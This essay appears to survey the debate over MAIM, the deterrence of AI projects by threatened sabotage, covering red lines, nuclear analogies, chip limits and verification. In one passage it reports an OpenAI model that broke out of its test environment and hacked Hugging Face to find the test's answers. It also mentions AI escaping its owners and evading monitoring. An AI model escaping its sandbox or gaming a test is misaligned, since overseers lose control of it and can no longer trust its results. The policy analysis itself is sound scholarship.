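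The illustration scores holding back as zero, which assumes that the state's rival won't then win the race. A state that doubts this has more reason to race, but perhaps less than one might expect, because a project with a 90% chance of being stopped offers little protection. The state might do better to spend the money on sabotaging its rival.

### If the rival races anyway

In their reply to RAND, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival pursuing superintelligence at all costs. Graded responses would still signal other states' resolve. Those states would reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as recursion, giving the rival a reason to choose safer ones. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked it. If it kept hardening its project and refusing to negotiate, everyone would know what it intended. They also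 doubt that a state facing all this would race at all costs.

Their supposition makes RAND's objection look easier to answer than it is. The state in the illustration races because it has weighed the gains and losses and has little to lose, not because it is fanatical.

The argument about methods is the best part of the reply. Suppose the state could also develop AI more slowly, with human researchers in charge, for a gain of 40 at the same cost of 5. Suppose too that rivals would leave this project alone. With no threat of sabotage, the state prefers recursion, which yields 95, compared with 35 for the slower method. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping a recursion, it yields only 5, and the state chooses the slower method without any need for punishment. Rehman and colleagues compared being sabotaged with halting AI development altogether, but a state that can switch to something nearly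 as good has much more to lose by provoking an attack. This answers a good deal of their objection, provided that rivals can tell the two methods apart and that the slower one doesn't lead to the same dominance a few years later, which rivals would also want to stop.

The argument about costs is weaker. Hardening is expensive, but it also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If the state in the illustration spends another 10 on protection and cuts the chance of being stopped from 90% to 70%, its expected gain rises from 5 to 15. By prompting the state to protect itself, the threat has made racing more attractive than it was before the protection. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that building the protection takes time, during which rivals might catch up or negotiate, though that benefit comes from delay rather than deterrence.

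Using sabotage as a warning is harder than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in their reply. Elsewhere in the same article, they say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack. That may be true of sabotage meant only to make a project fail. But graded responses require the attacker to identify itself, at least privately, because a developer that mistakes a corrupted training run for a software bug has received no warning. An attack that takes few resources and can be denied is also weak evidence of resolve, since a government that was bluffing could carry it out too.

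Hardening its labs may not reveal a state's intentions, since it might do so because it wants to dominate the world or because it has read that foreign governments plan to sabotage them. Two of the RAND authors have since recommended making AI projects more resilient as a way to prevent war, Mazarr in his 2026 essay and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). Refusing every offer of inspection would be better evidence of a bid for dominance, though a state might also refuse because it feared spying.

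Hendrycks and Khoja say that once a rival has shown its intentions, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps," which they don't specify. If these steps include serious harm outside the AI project, or a real risk of war, then the racing state does have more to lose than its project, and RAND's objection no longer holds. But MAIM then depends on the responses its authors most want to avoid, and the racing state has to believe that other states would carry them out against a nuclear power.

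## Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction feature by feature. Their article came out in 2025, between RAND's March commentary, which they credited for some of their points, and Hendrycks and Khoja's September 22 reply to the article. They restated the proposal as a bargain between the United States and China, much as Delaney did later in his three claims. The two countries agree to slow down to avoid a war, and the balance of power stays roughly where it is. The same logic could apply if China were ahead.

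This bargain is less mutual than MAIM's name suggests, because the leader gives up a chance at dominance while the follower was probably losing the race anyway. The leader therefore has more reason to try to escape it.

### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation very likely and a first strike therefore pointless. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

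| What made nuclear deterrence work | Does MAIM have it? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger: states may own nuclear weapons but not launch them | No | AI improves gradually, so a state can creep forward without taking any one step that obviously calls for a response |
| A visible attack: a state sees the missiles coming in time to react | No | Developers may hide training underground or spread it over many sites, and even open work may not reveal how dangerous an AI is |
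| Attribution: the victim knows whom to strike | No | An AI could imitate another country's hackers, or attack with no clear operator behind it |
| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break a state's defenses and keep it from striking back |
| Retaliation that reliably succeeds | Unclear | Developers could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere |
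| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear | Advanced AI might escape its owners, whereas a warhead is inert until someone launches it |
| Shared understanding of all this | No | Governments don't yet operate on MAIM's principles |

The nuclear side of the comparison is somewhat idealized. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD has succeeded even though events have strained its assumptions. They don't give examples, but one of several occurred on September 26, 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

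In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney also qualify their first feature. The rule that states may own nuclear weapons but not launch them applies only to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. For other countries, building the weapons is the red line. MAIM also sets the red line at building, so efforts to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons may be a better comparison than the standoff between existing nuclear powers.

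### What changes if MAIM is preemption

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that the list uses standards meant for retaliation, when MAIM is a proposal about preemption. They are right about how MAIM is supposed to work, though Hendrycks and colleagues did invite the comparison with MAD.

Two comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article also defended the proposal. One refers to what "we discuss" in the paper, so one of its authors presumably wrote it. The second commenter, who offered "my view" and didn't state any connection to the paper, thought that some items on the list confused MAIM with a war between AI systems, in which one country's AI attacks and the other's hits back.

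Attribution matters much less on this reading, because a saboteur already knows whose project it wants to stop, while the victim of a nuclear attack has to know who launched it before retaliating.

Untraceable sabotage creates a different problem because the victim may blame the wrong country. Delaney noted in December 2025 that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. If Russian agents ruined a training run, the United States might blame China and retaliate against it.

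The survival of retaliatory forces also matters less than in nuclear deterrence. As the second commenter observed, sabotaging a country's AI project doesn't generally stop that country from sabotaging yours, because its hackers, agents and missiles are mostly somewhere else.

But a secure second strike also let a government that doubted a warning of nuclear attack wait and still respond later. Mazarr pointed out that under MAIM, a government that waits may lose the chance to act at all. So MAIM can work without a second strike, but it is a good deal less stable. Its defenders' best answer is that governments would still have some time to think. The first commenter expected a recursion to take months and to be visible from outside.

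Judging MAIM as preemption makes several of the other contrasts more serious. A state that preempts has to predict where unfinished work will lead, so it depends more on a clear trigger and good visibility than a state that retaliates after a nuclear explosion, which nobody can mistake for ordinary activity.

Reliability also matters more for sabotage than for nuclear retaliation, because sabotage has to stop a project, not just cause harm. The missiles from a single submarine could destroy enough cities to make almost any attack a mistake, but an AI project that loses half its computers can carry on with the rest. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that the United States has dozens of major data center campuses under several companies. The second commenter accepted that poor visibility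 and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thought neither was a problem yet, because labs had "terrible security" and there were few frontier data centers.

The contrast about control mostly strengthens the case for MAIM, because the AI that might escape is the one that rivals want to stop, and the danger of escape gives even friendly countries a reason to interfere. That danger is also less hypothetical than in 2025. In a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

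Saboteurs could also lose control of their own weapons. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the US government's estimate. An attack meant for one training run could spread too, and the victim might not believe that the wider damage was an accident.

Preemption needs shared understanding as much as retaliation does. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that national security agencies already know what is at stake. They say intelligence officers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and cyber commands little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centers, because this is their job even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones.

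That is a good reason to expect spying and preparation, but a weaker reason to expect a head of state to order an attack that could start a war, or to expect the other side to anticipate it. Delaney mentions that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. One reader of his review thought that China's leaders would find the idea outlandish, and that Chinese tech executives could reassure them that the country was only slightly behind. Another reader recalled that Soviet leaders had long clung to a false theory of heredity because Stalin had approved it.

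### Whether a small lead can become dominance

A rival can wait if the leader never gets far enough ahead to dominate it, which Wildeford and Delaney thought was quite possible. AI had advanced at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, and China had stayed about six months behind the United States. They also thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals well enough to keep deterring a country with better AI.

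Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. They say states can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

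Chief executives of AI companies have an interest in making AI sound powerful, so their forecasts are weak evidence that a recursion would work that well, though they may still frighten rival governments. The steady progress of 2022 to 2025 isn't strong evidence against a recursion either, because humans were still doing most of the research.

The argument about theft is stronger. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) described a study that found all the new American AI data centers vulnerable to Chinese spies. Its authors said it had circulated in the White House. The tenfold speedup would turn a six-month lag into about five years of progress, but a rival that stole the leader's best model every month would never be more than about ten months of progress behind.

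Anyone who stole a model would still need chips to run it, a difficulty Delaney also raises in his review. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, though it called the American lead fragile. If the owner of a model has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, a thief with a fifth as many chips can run only about 2,000. Theft would keep the gap between them smaller, but probably wouldn't close it.

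Wildeford and Delaney's point about theft is also in tension with their doubts about sabotage. Spies who can copy a model out of a lab may be able to damage one there, although changing files unnoticed is harder than copying them. If American labs are too poorly protected against theft for the United States to keep a big lead, they are probably also fairly easy to sabotage, at least for now.

In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI's greatest effect on global security would depend on whether it could undermine nuclear deterrence. Delaney thinks undermining it would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence. Countries can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A country with those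 warheads could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to conquer.

A state might interfere with its rival's AI anyway. Another reader of Delaney's review argued that China's instinct for keeping up with the United States would be enough to make it steal from American projects or try to weaken them, but that it might not go much further unless it feared suddenly losing its sovereignty. That seems plausible, and if it's right, the dispute over dominance is more about how severe the sabotage would be than whether it would happen.

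### Whether the saboteur could be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem for MAIM is that a threat of sabotage might itself be deterred. A country that wants to attack a data center has to consider how the owner will respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran fits the idea of preemption, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed their reactors. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear program, and China tested its first bomb the next month. The United States held back even before China had the bomb, so it's hard to be confident that either country would attack the other now that both have large nuclear arsenals.

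Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as evidence that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The review was a little vaguer than their summary, allowing for nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks," including attacks on civilian infrastructure. A cyberattack that left a large city without power might count, but a corrupted training run hardly would. The American threat is therefore believable as a deterrent to the most destructive kinds of maiming, but not very believable for quiet sabotage.

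In defending vague red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as the reason nobody has taken down the US power grid. But if the threat protects the grid, it may also protect the power plants that supply AI data centers, which Hendrycks has suggested as targets. Their example is therefore also evidence that the United States could deter some of the sabotage MAIM depends on.

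Missiles would be even riskier because, as Delaney notes, the United States apparently couldn't tell whether long-range missiles fired by China at American data centers carried nuclear warheads. By contrast, a reader of his review expected the United States to answer Chinese cyberattacks mainly with its own, because these would give officials who wanted revenge an easier option than war. That would make quiet sabotage safer for China, but both sides might spend years hacking each other without either giving up its most ambitious projects.

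### Hardening and massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse the bargain. It could promise in advance to retaliate massively for any maiming attack, harden its AI projects, and make it difficult for rivals to learn how advanced those projects were or where to strike. They call this risky and don't quite recommend it, but they think it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM would be without strong coordination about red lines and escalation. It would also preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory. In their view, a settlement with China would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

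Wildeford and Delaney also expect domestic politics to interfere. A president who negotiated because of a Chinese threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail, even if negotiating was wise. Antiwar feeling could also push the country into a settlement it should have refused.

The second commenter called the promise of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" because it could protect a data center without new physical defenses. The commenter thought this approach was plausible but destabilizing, and could imagine other states treating an attempt to escape MAIM as an act of war once they took AI seriously enough. In their September reply, Hendrycks and Khoja warned that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

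A promise of massive retaliation has the same weakness that critics found in John Foster Dulles's version in the 1950s: nobody expects a country to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation, so rivals could continue with minor provocations. To stop those, the United States would need hardening, which takes longer than making a promise. Rivals that saw this work under way would have a reason to attack before it was finished.

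Hardening may also be less effective than it sounds. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Brookings lists underground construction, air defenses and jamming as possible protections, but finds them costly and perhaps unreliable against long attacks by cheap drones or damage to the power supply. These data centers were within easy reach of a country already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether China could do the same in Virginia. But they do show that a government will attack data centers in a war and can do so without especially advanced weapons.

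The bigger difficulty is that hardening would weaken Wildeford and Delaney's own case that superintelligence might not bring domination. They based that case partly on China's ability to steal American models, which good security would prevent. A hidden, well-protected American project would be more likely to get far ahead, so China would have more reason to stop it and fewer ways to do so without missiles. The strategy works best if the threat of American retaliation would deter China from attacking even then.

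Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has proposed nearly the opposite in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The United States and China would agree to slow down, open their AI research to each other, and make data centers built after the agreement easy to destroy. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or they could build in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without bloodshed if the agreement collapsed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction."

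Plan A would use a treaty to provide much of what Wildeford and Delaney found missing from MAIM. Open research would let each side see what the other was doing, the end of the agreement would be a fairly clear trigger, and a kill switch should be more reliable than a cyberattack. But the two governments would have to reach the agreement while their data centers were still ordinary ones under their own control. The team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

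## Abecassis's seven conditions and the case for earlier red lines

David Abecassis checked MAIM against conditions that any deterrent threat has to meet, nuclear or not, whereas Wildeford and Delaney compared it with one historical standoff. He drew partly on *Understanding Deterrence*, an earlier work by RAND's Michael Mazarr. MIRI published his essay in April 2025, in a series whose pieces represent only their authors' views.

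His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. Washington deliberately leaves its response vague, but the act it wants to prevent is fairly clear. China can't invade without a large attack, and satellite images would show the fleet gathering. MAIM has to meet the same conditions, but the act it is meant to deter is much harder to detect.

| Condition for deterrence | How MAIM fares, according to Abecassis |
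|---|---|
| A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Badly: a state can get most of the way to a recursion through ordinary progress |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Badly: even developers struggle to judge what their models can do |
| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | Badly: the proposal gives examples but no precise definition |
| The deterrer is credibly able to act | Doubtful: sabotage would probably delay a project, not stop it |
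| The deterrer is credibly willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks, though an escalation ladder might help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the likely gain | Probably not, unless rivals also threaten wider punishment |
| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain: caution helps, but fear and ambition could outweigh it |

On the fourth condition, Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice interference and could restore a backup, as Mowshowitz also argued. It is hard to spread destructive malware to all of the hardware. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and AI chips come in several designs and sit in buildings that different companies run. An operator who saw the damage spreading could switch off the power. He adds that in tabletop exercises, sabotage has often slowed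 both countries without halting either.

Abecassis agrees with Rehman and colleagues that delay alone won't deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, but the seventh condition partly makes up for this. In the earlier illustration of RAND's objection, a state raced despite a 90% chance of failure because its average result was slightly positive. Many governments are more cautious, and the near certainty of losing a huge investment might deter them.

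However, private companies do most of the research, so a government has to restrain its own companies to respect a red line. If a cautious government hesitates to do this, perhaps because it fears spoiling their chance of winning, the companies carry on, and the government could cross the line without ever deciding to.

### Why AI research ability makes a poor red line

Abecassis considers the red line the main problem with MAIM. Hendrycks had written on X that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage." Abecassis replies that a recursion might go too fast to detect and sabotage, and that a rival that waits for one to begin is acting at the last possible moment. The step from acceptable automated programming to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short.

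One response is to draw the line a little earlier, when an AI becomes able to automate AI research instead of when it is used to do so. But a company that builds a better programming model for its customers will probably also get a better AI researcher. Uranium is easier to regulate because inspectors can measure how enriched it is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, so a treaty can set a limit between the two without closing any power plants. AI has no obvious gap like this between its commercial and dangerous uses.

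The ability is also hard to predict. Abecassis notes that developers haven't been able to forecast how good their next model will be even at a narrow task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Overall trends can change too. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A government that had set a red line by extending the older trend would have overestimated how long its rival would take to reach it.

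A model can also improve after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code, and they can improve it further by giving it tools and software for working through long tasks. An inspector who tested a model just after pretraining could therefore badly underestimate how capable it would later be.

Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, show how large the effect can be. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a red line based on pretraining loss would have ranked the two models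 in the wrong order.

Finally, a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis expects the help that AI gives AI researchers to increase smoothly, so no single day's progress will clearly cross a line. The definition of a recursion as fully autonomous research makes this tactic easier.

Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does its share 100 times as fast as people would. The overall speed then depends mostly on how much of the work people still do.

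| Share of the work done by AI | Speed compared with people working alone |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

A lab that left a tenth of the work to people would move nine times as fast as before, close to the tenfold speedup assumed earlier for a recursion, and could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the larger speedups, but a lab could still gain a great deal without crossing the red line.

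The table also contains some good news for MAIM, because automating the first half of the work only doubles its speed. Rivals can therefore ignore many small steps without falling far behind. But the steps that matter most come last, when rivals have the least time to respond.

A more exact definition wouldn't necessarily help. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea. A forecaster told them, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is concrete, for example, but a developer could train a model to stay just below it, or a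 model could exceed it and still be poor at research. Another researcher worried that a red line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late.

### Whether threats can win the transparency they need

Abecassis finds it circular to expect states to get inspections by threatening sabotage. A state has to know which projects are dangerous before it can threaten them. If it needs inspections to find out, it can't use that threat to get the inspections.

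The only solution Abecassis sees is to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. A state could then demand inspections without first knowing where the dangerous work was. He says this appears to be unprecedented. He expects states to resist it as blackmail, and thinks any information they gave under such pressure would need very careful checking.

There is a partial precedent, though not an encouraging one. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after the head of the UN weapons inspectors reported that Iraq wasn't cooperating. They hit suspected weapons sites, Republican Guard barracks and an oil refinery. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and had accepted inspections only after losing a war. Even so, it kept the inspectors out for almost four years after the bombing, which denied the attackers the transparency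 their threat was meant to secure.

Governments could partly break this circle by using the rough evidence they already have, from spies, satellite photographs and companies' own announcements, to demand better evidence. They could also make refusal of an inspection the red line, since everyone would know when a state had turned inspectors away. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that deterrence can start with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification."

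That is a reasonable answer to the logical objection, but a practical one remains, because states would have to make their first threats when they knew least about each other's projects. The circularity objection therefore doesn't rule out starting MAIM, but it suggests that the beginning would be the most dangerous part.

### Moving the line to chips and computing power

Abecassis spends only a few sentences on his own proposal, which is to draw red lines at making advanced chips or at gathering enough computing power in data centers for frontier AI. Deterrence would then begin before states had developed advanced AI. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits.

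Such lines meet the first three conditions much better. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and didn't start volume production there until late 2024. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. Data centers can go up much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. But it's hard to hide a building that uses as much electricity as a small city, and rivals wouldn't need to know what software was running inside, because the line would apply to the computers themselves.

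The loss might be greater than "some other benefits" suggests, because companies use the same kinds of chips for research and for serving customers. The best answer to RAND's objection was that a threatened state could switch to a safer way of developing AI. A red line at chip production weakens that answer because it would block much of the safer method along with the dangerous one, so a state would give up far more by complying.

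Attacks would also be harder to justify. Striking a chip factory years before its chips could help produce a superintelligence would clearly be preventive. Many of the most important factories are in Taiwan, where an attack could start the war that Abecassis uses as his example of something to deter. Even if all production stopped, companies could keep using the chips they already owned.

Building a frontier model may also take fewer chips than people thought. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. backslashN singled out Plan A, which would let countries share their algorithms because inspectors would monitor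 every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have needed more.

The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 29,000 of them to do 10^26 operations in 100 days. Those chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and fill a large data center, which a foreign intelligence service could probably find.

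But suppose better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could get the same result with about 1,100 chips, which would be much easier to hide. Rivals would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses. *Against racing to AGI* gave much the same reason for expecting deterrence to be temporary.

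### Other safety researchers' versions

A month after Abecassis's essay, his MIRI colleagues Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that describes four possible futures. In the one they prefer, countries build an "off switch," the ability to jointly stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it. In the second, the United States races to control AI worldwide. In the third, today's light regulation continues. The fourth, "Threat of Sabotage," is a regime like MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high, its risk of losing control of AI as medium and its risk of misuse as low. They rate light regulation as having a medium risk of war but a high risk of both loss of control and misuse.

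Barnett and Scher add a measure they call breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. For the regime to be stable, the country's rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond in less time than that. They can meet this condition by watching more closely, getting better at sabotage, or making breakout slower.

Countries could slow breakout by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the 1922 Washington treaty. This goes further than Abecassis's proposal to deter new construction, and it would deal with chips companies already own. Barnett and Scher also ask what a "palatable and viable version" of countries placing bombs under one another's data centers would be, and Plan A's kill switches are one later answer.

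Even this might not be enough once AI systems can do AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that breakout could then be very quick, even with limited computing power, so countries might also have to delete their best systems and go back to weaker ones. They expect deletion to be difficult to verify. A trained model is a set of files, so an inspector who watched a company delete one copy couldn't be sure it hadn't kept another.

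For this reason, it's better to draw the line before such systems exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would halt the advance of AI before anyone creates systems that could automate AI research. A treaty would also address a danger that Barnett and Scher think mutual sabotage could leave in place. Even if the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither was seeking dominance, they might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

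By late 2026, people at the leading companies were also proposing limits. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Unlike MAIM's red line, each limit comes with a condition for crossing it, which gives a lab that stops a goal to work toward.

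Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, as the Sonnet and o3 scores show. Labs could also change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would add measures of general capability, of how well an AI can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Labs would probably find that mix harder to manipulate, but a foreign government would have more trouble checking it from outside.

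Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half of the computing power goes to serving customers. Such a limit would preserve many of the benefits that Abecassis was ready to delay. Checking it would require far more access to a company than counting its buildings does. The company would have to log every job its chips ran, and someone would have to decide which jobs counted as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think a basic version of this check would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead auditors.

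### The authors' reply, and the evidence from 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja first answer Abecassis's objection about speed, which depends on a recursion producing superintelligence within days or weeks. They say that most projections put this at months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections could support earlier lines with a wider safety margin. They are therefore open to Abecassis's solution, but they expect transparency to come first and make earlier lines possible, while he wants lines that states can already monitor.

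Both orders have merit. Limits on what companies do with their chips require transparency, as Dean and Larsen's proposal shows. Limits on the number of factories or large data centers require much less, so governments could adopt them sooner if they were willing to accept the economic cost.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence requires precise red lines, though they agree that a term as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work. Besides the American threats against cyberattacks, they cite the law, where deliberately vague terms such as "reasonable" still constrain behavior. They say tax law, one of the few areas that avoids such terms, is particularly fragile.

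The comparison with the law leaves out the courts. People can live with a duty to take reasonable care because a judge will settle any dispute about what it means. No court could do this for the United States and China, so each would interpret the red line for itself and might attack based on its own interpretation. Taiwan is also a poor precedent for a vague line, because American policy there is ambiguous mainly about how the United States would respond, and much less about what would provoke a response.

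Their better argument is that governments can start with a vague red line and clarify it by talking. To do this, the governments need measurements that both sides accept. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same country and want to cooperate, but each measures pretraining loss with its own code. According to oaoage, this means outsiders can compare how quickly the two companies' losses have fallen, but not the numbers themselves. American and Chinese officials would start with less trust and less information.

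The amount of AI research that AI already does is a good test of the proposed red line. Anthropic estimated this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

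So far, automation hasn't produced a sudden leap. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, which found that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast. Earlier in the year, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from about 1.4 to 1.6 times. These modest speedups support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that rivals would have time to act. But the table above also implies modest speedups while people still do much of the work, so these estimates are little evidence of how fast the last stage would be.

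The same figures make the red line look less useful. By the paper's definition, Anthropic was far from a recursion in August, since none of its research was fully autonomous. Yet the share of work that Claude led had grown by more than 25 percentage points in six months. A rival that waited for full autonomy would have had no reason to respond to that growth. One that chose a lower threshold would have had to explain why 26% was acceptable and, say, 50% was not.

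A rival would also have trouble learning the number. Anthropic produced its estimate by sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including messages between employees, sorting them into categories, and having Claude judge how much of each kind of work AI did. A foreign intelligence agency would need similar access, and might reasonably distrust a rating that an AI company got from its own model. The interviews by Field and colleagues point toward mandatory reporting as a remedy. Almost all the researchers they interviewed favored some form of transparency, including many who disliked red lines.

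Negotiators might not have long to agree on one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. The article also describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

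The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If the doubling continued for that long, AI would be completing tasks about 180 times as long by the end of the talks as at the start. A limit based on what AI could do at the start would probably be obsolete before anyone signed it. A limit on chips would become less effective more slowly, and the two governments could check compliance before they agreed on what counts as a recursion.

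## Arnold's objection that rival AI projects cannot be observed reliably

A limit on chips is attractive because outsiders can count chips. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has written books on government secrecy and leaks, argues that counting them is not enough to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. He made the case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold calls MAIM compelling and thinks it could work, but only if the United States and China can follow each other's progress much better than he expects.

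### What outsiders can and can't see

Arnold first argues that the easiest things to observe may be the wrong ones to watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasizes chips, computing power and data centers. Arnold thinks new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning more from less data could matter just as much, and none of them requires a new building. His example is DeepSeek R1, which took far less money and infrastructure to develop than American frontier models did. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek had published the training cost of the underlying model weeks earlier, so this was partly a failure to pay attention, but a secret project would be harder to follow.

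Arnold's second objection is that a lab might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff," which would last minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, but even that could be too fast if rivals learn of it late.

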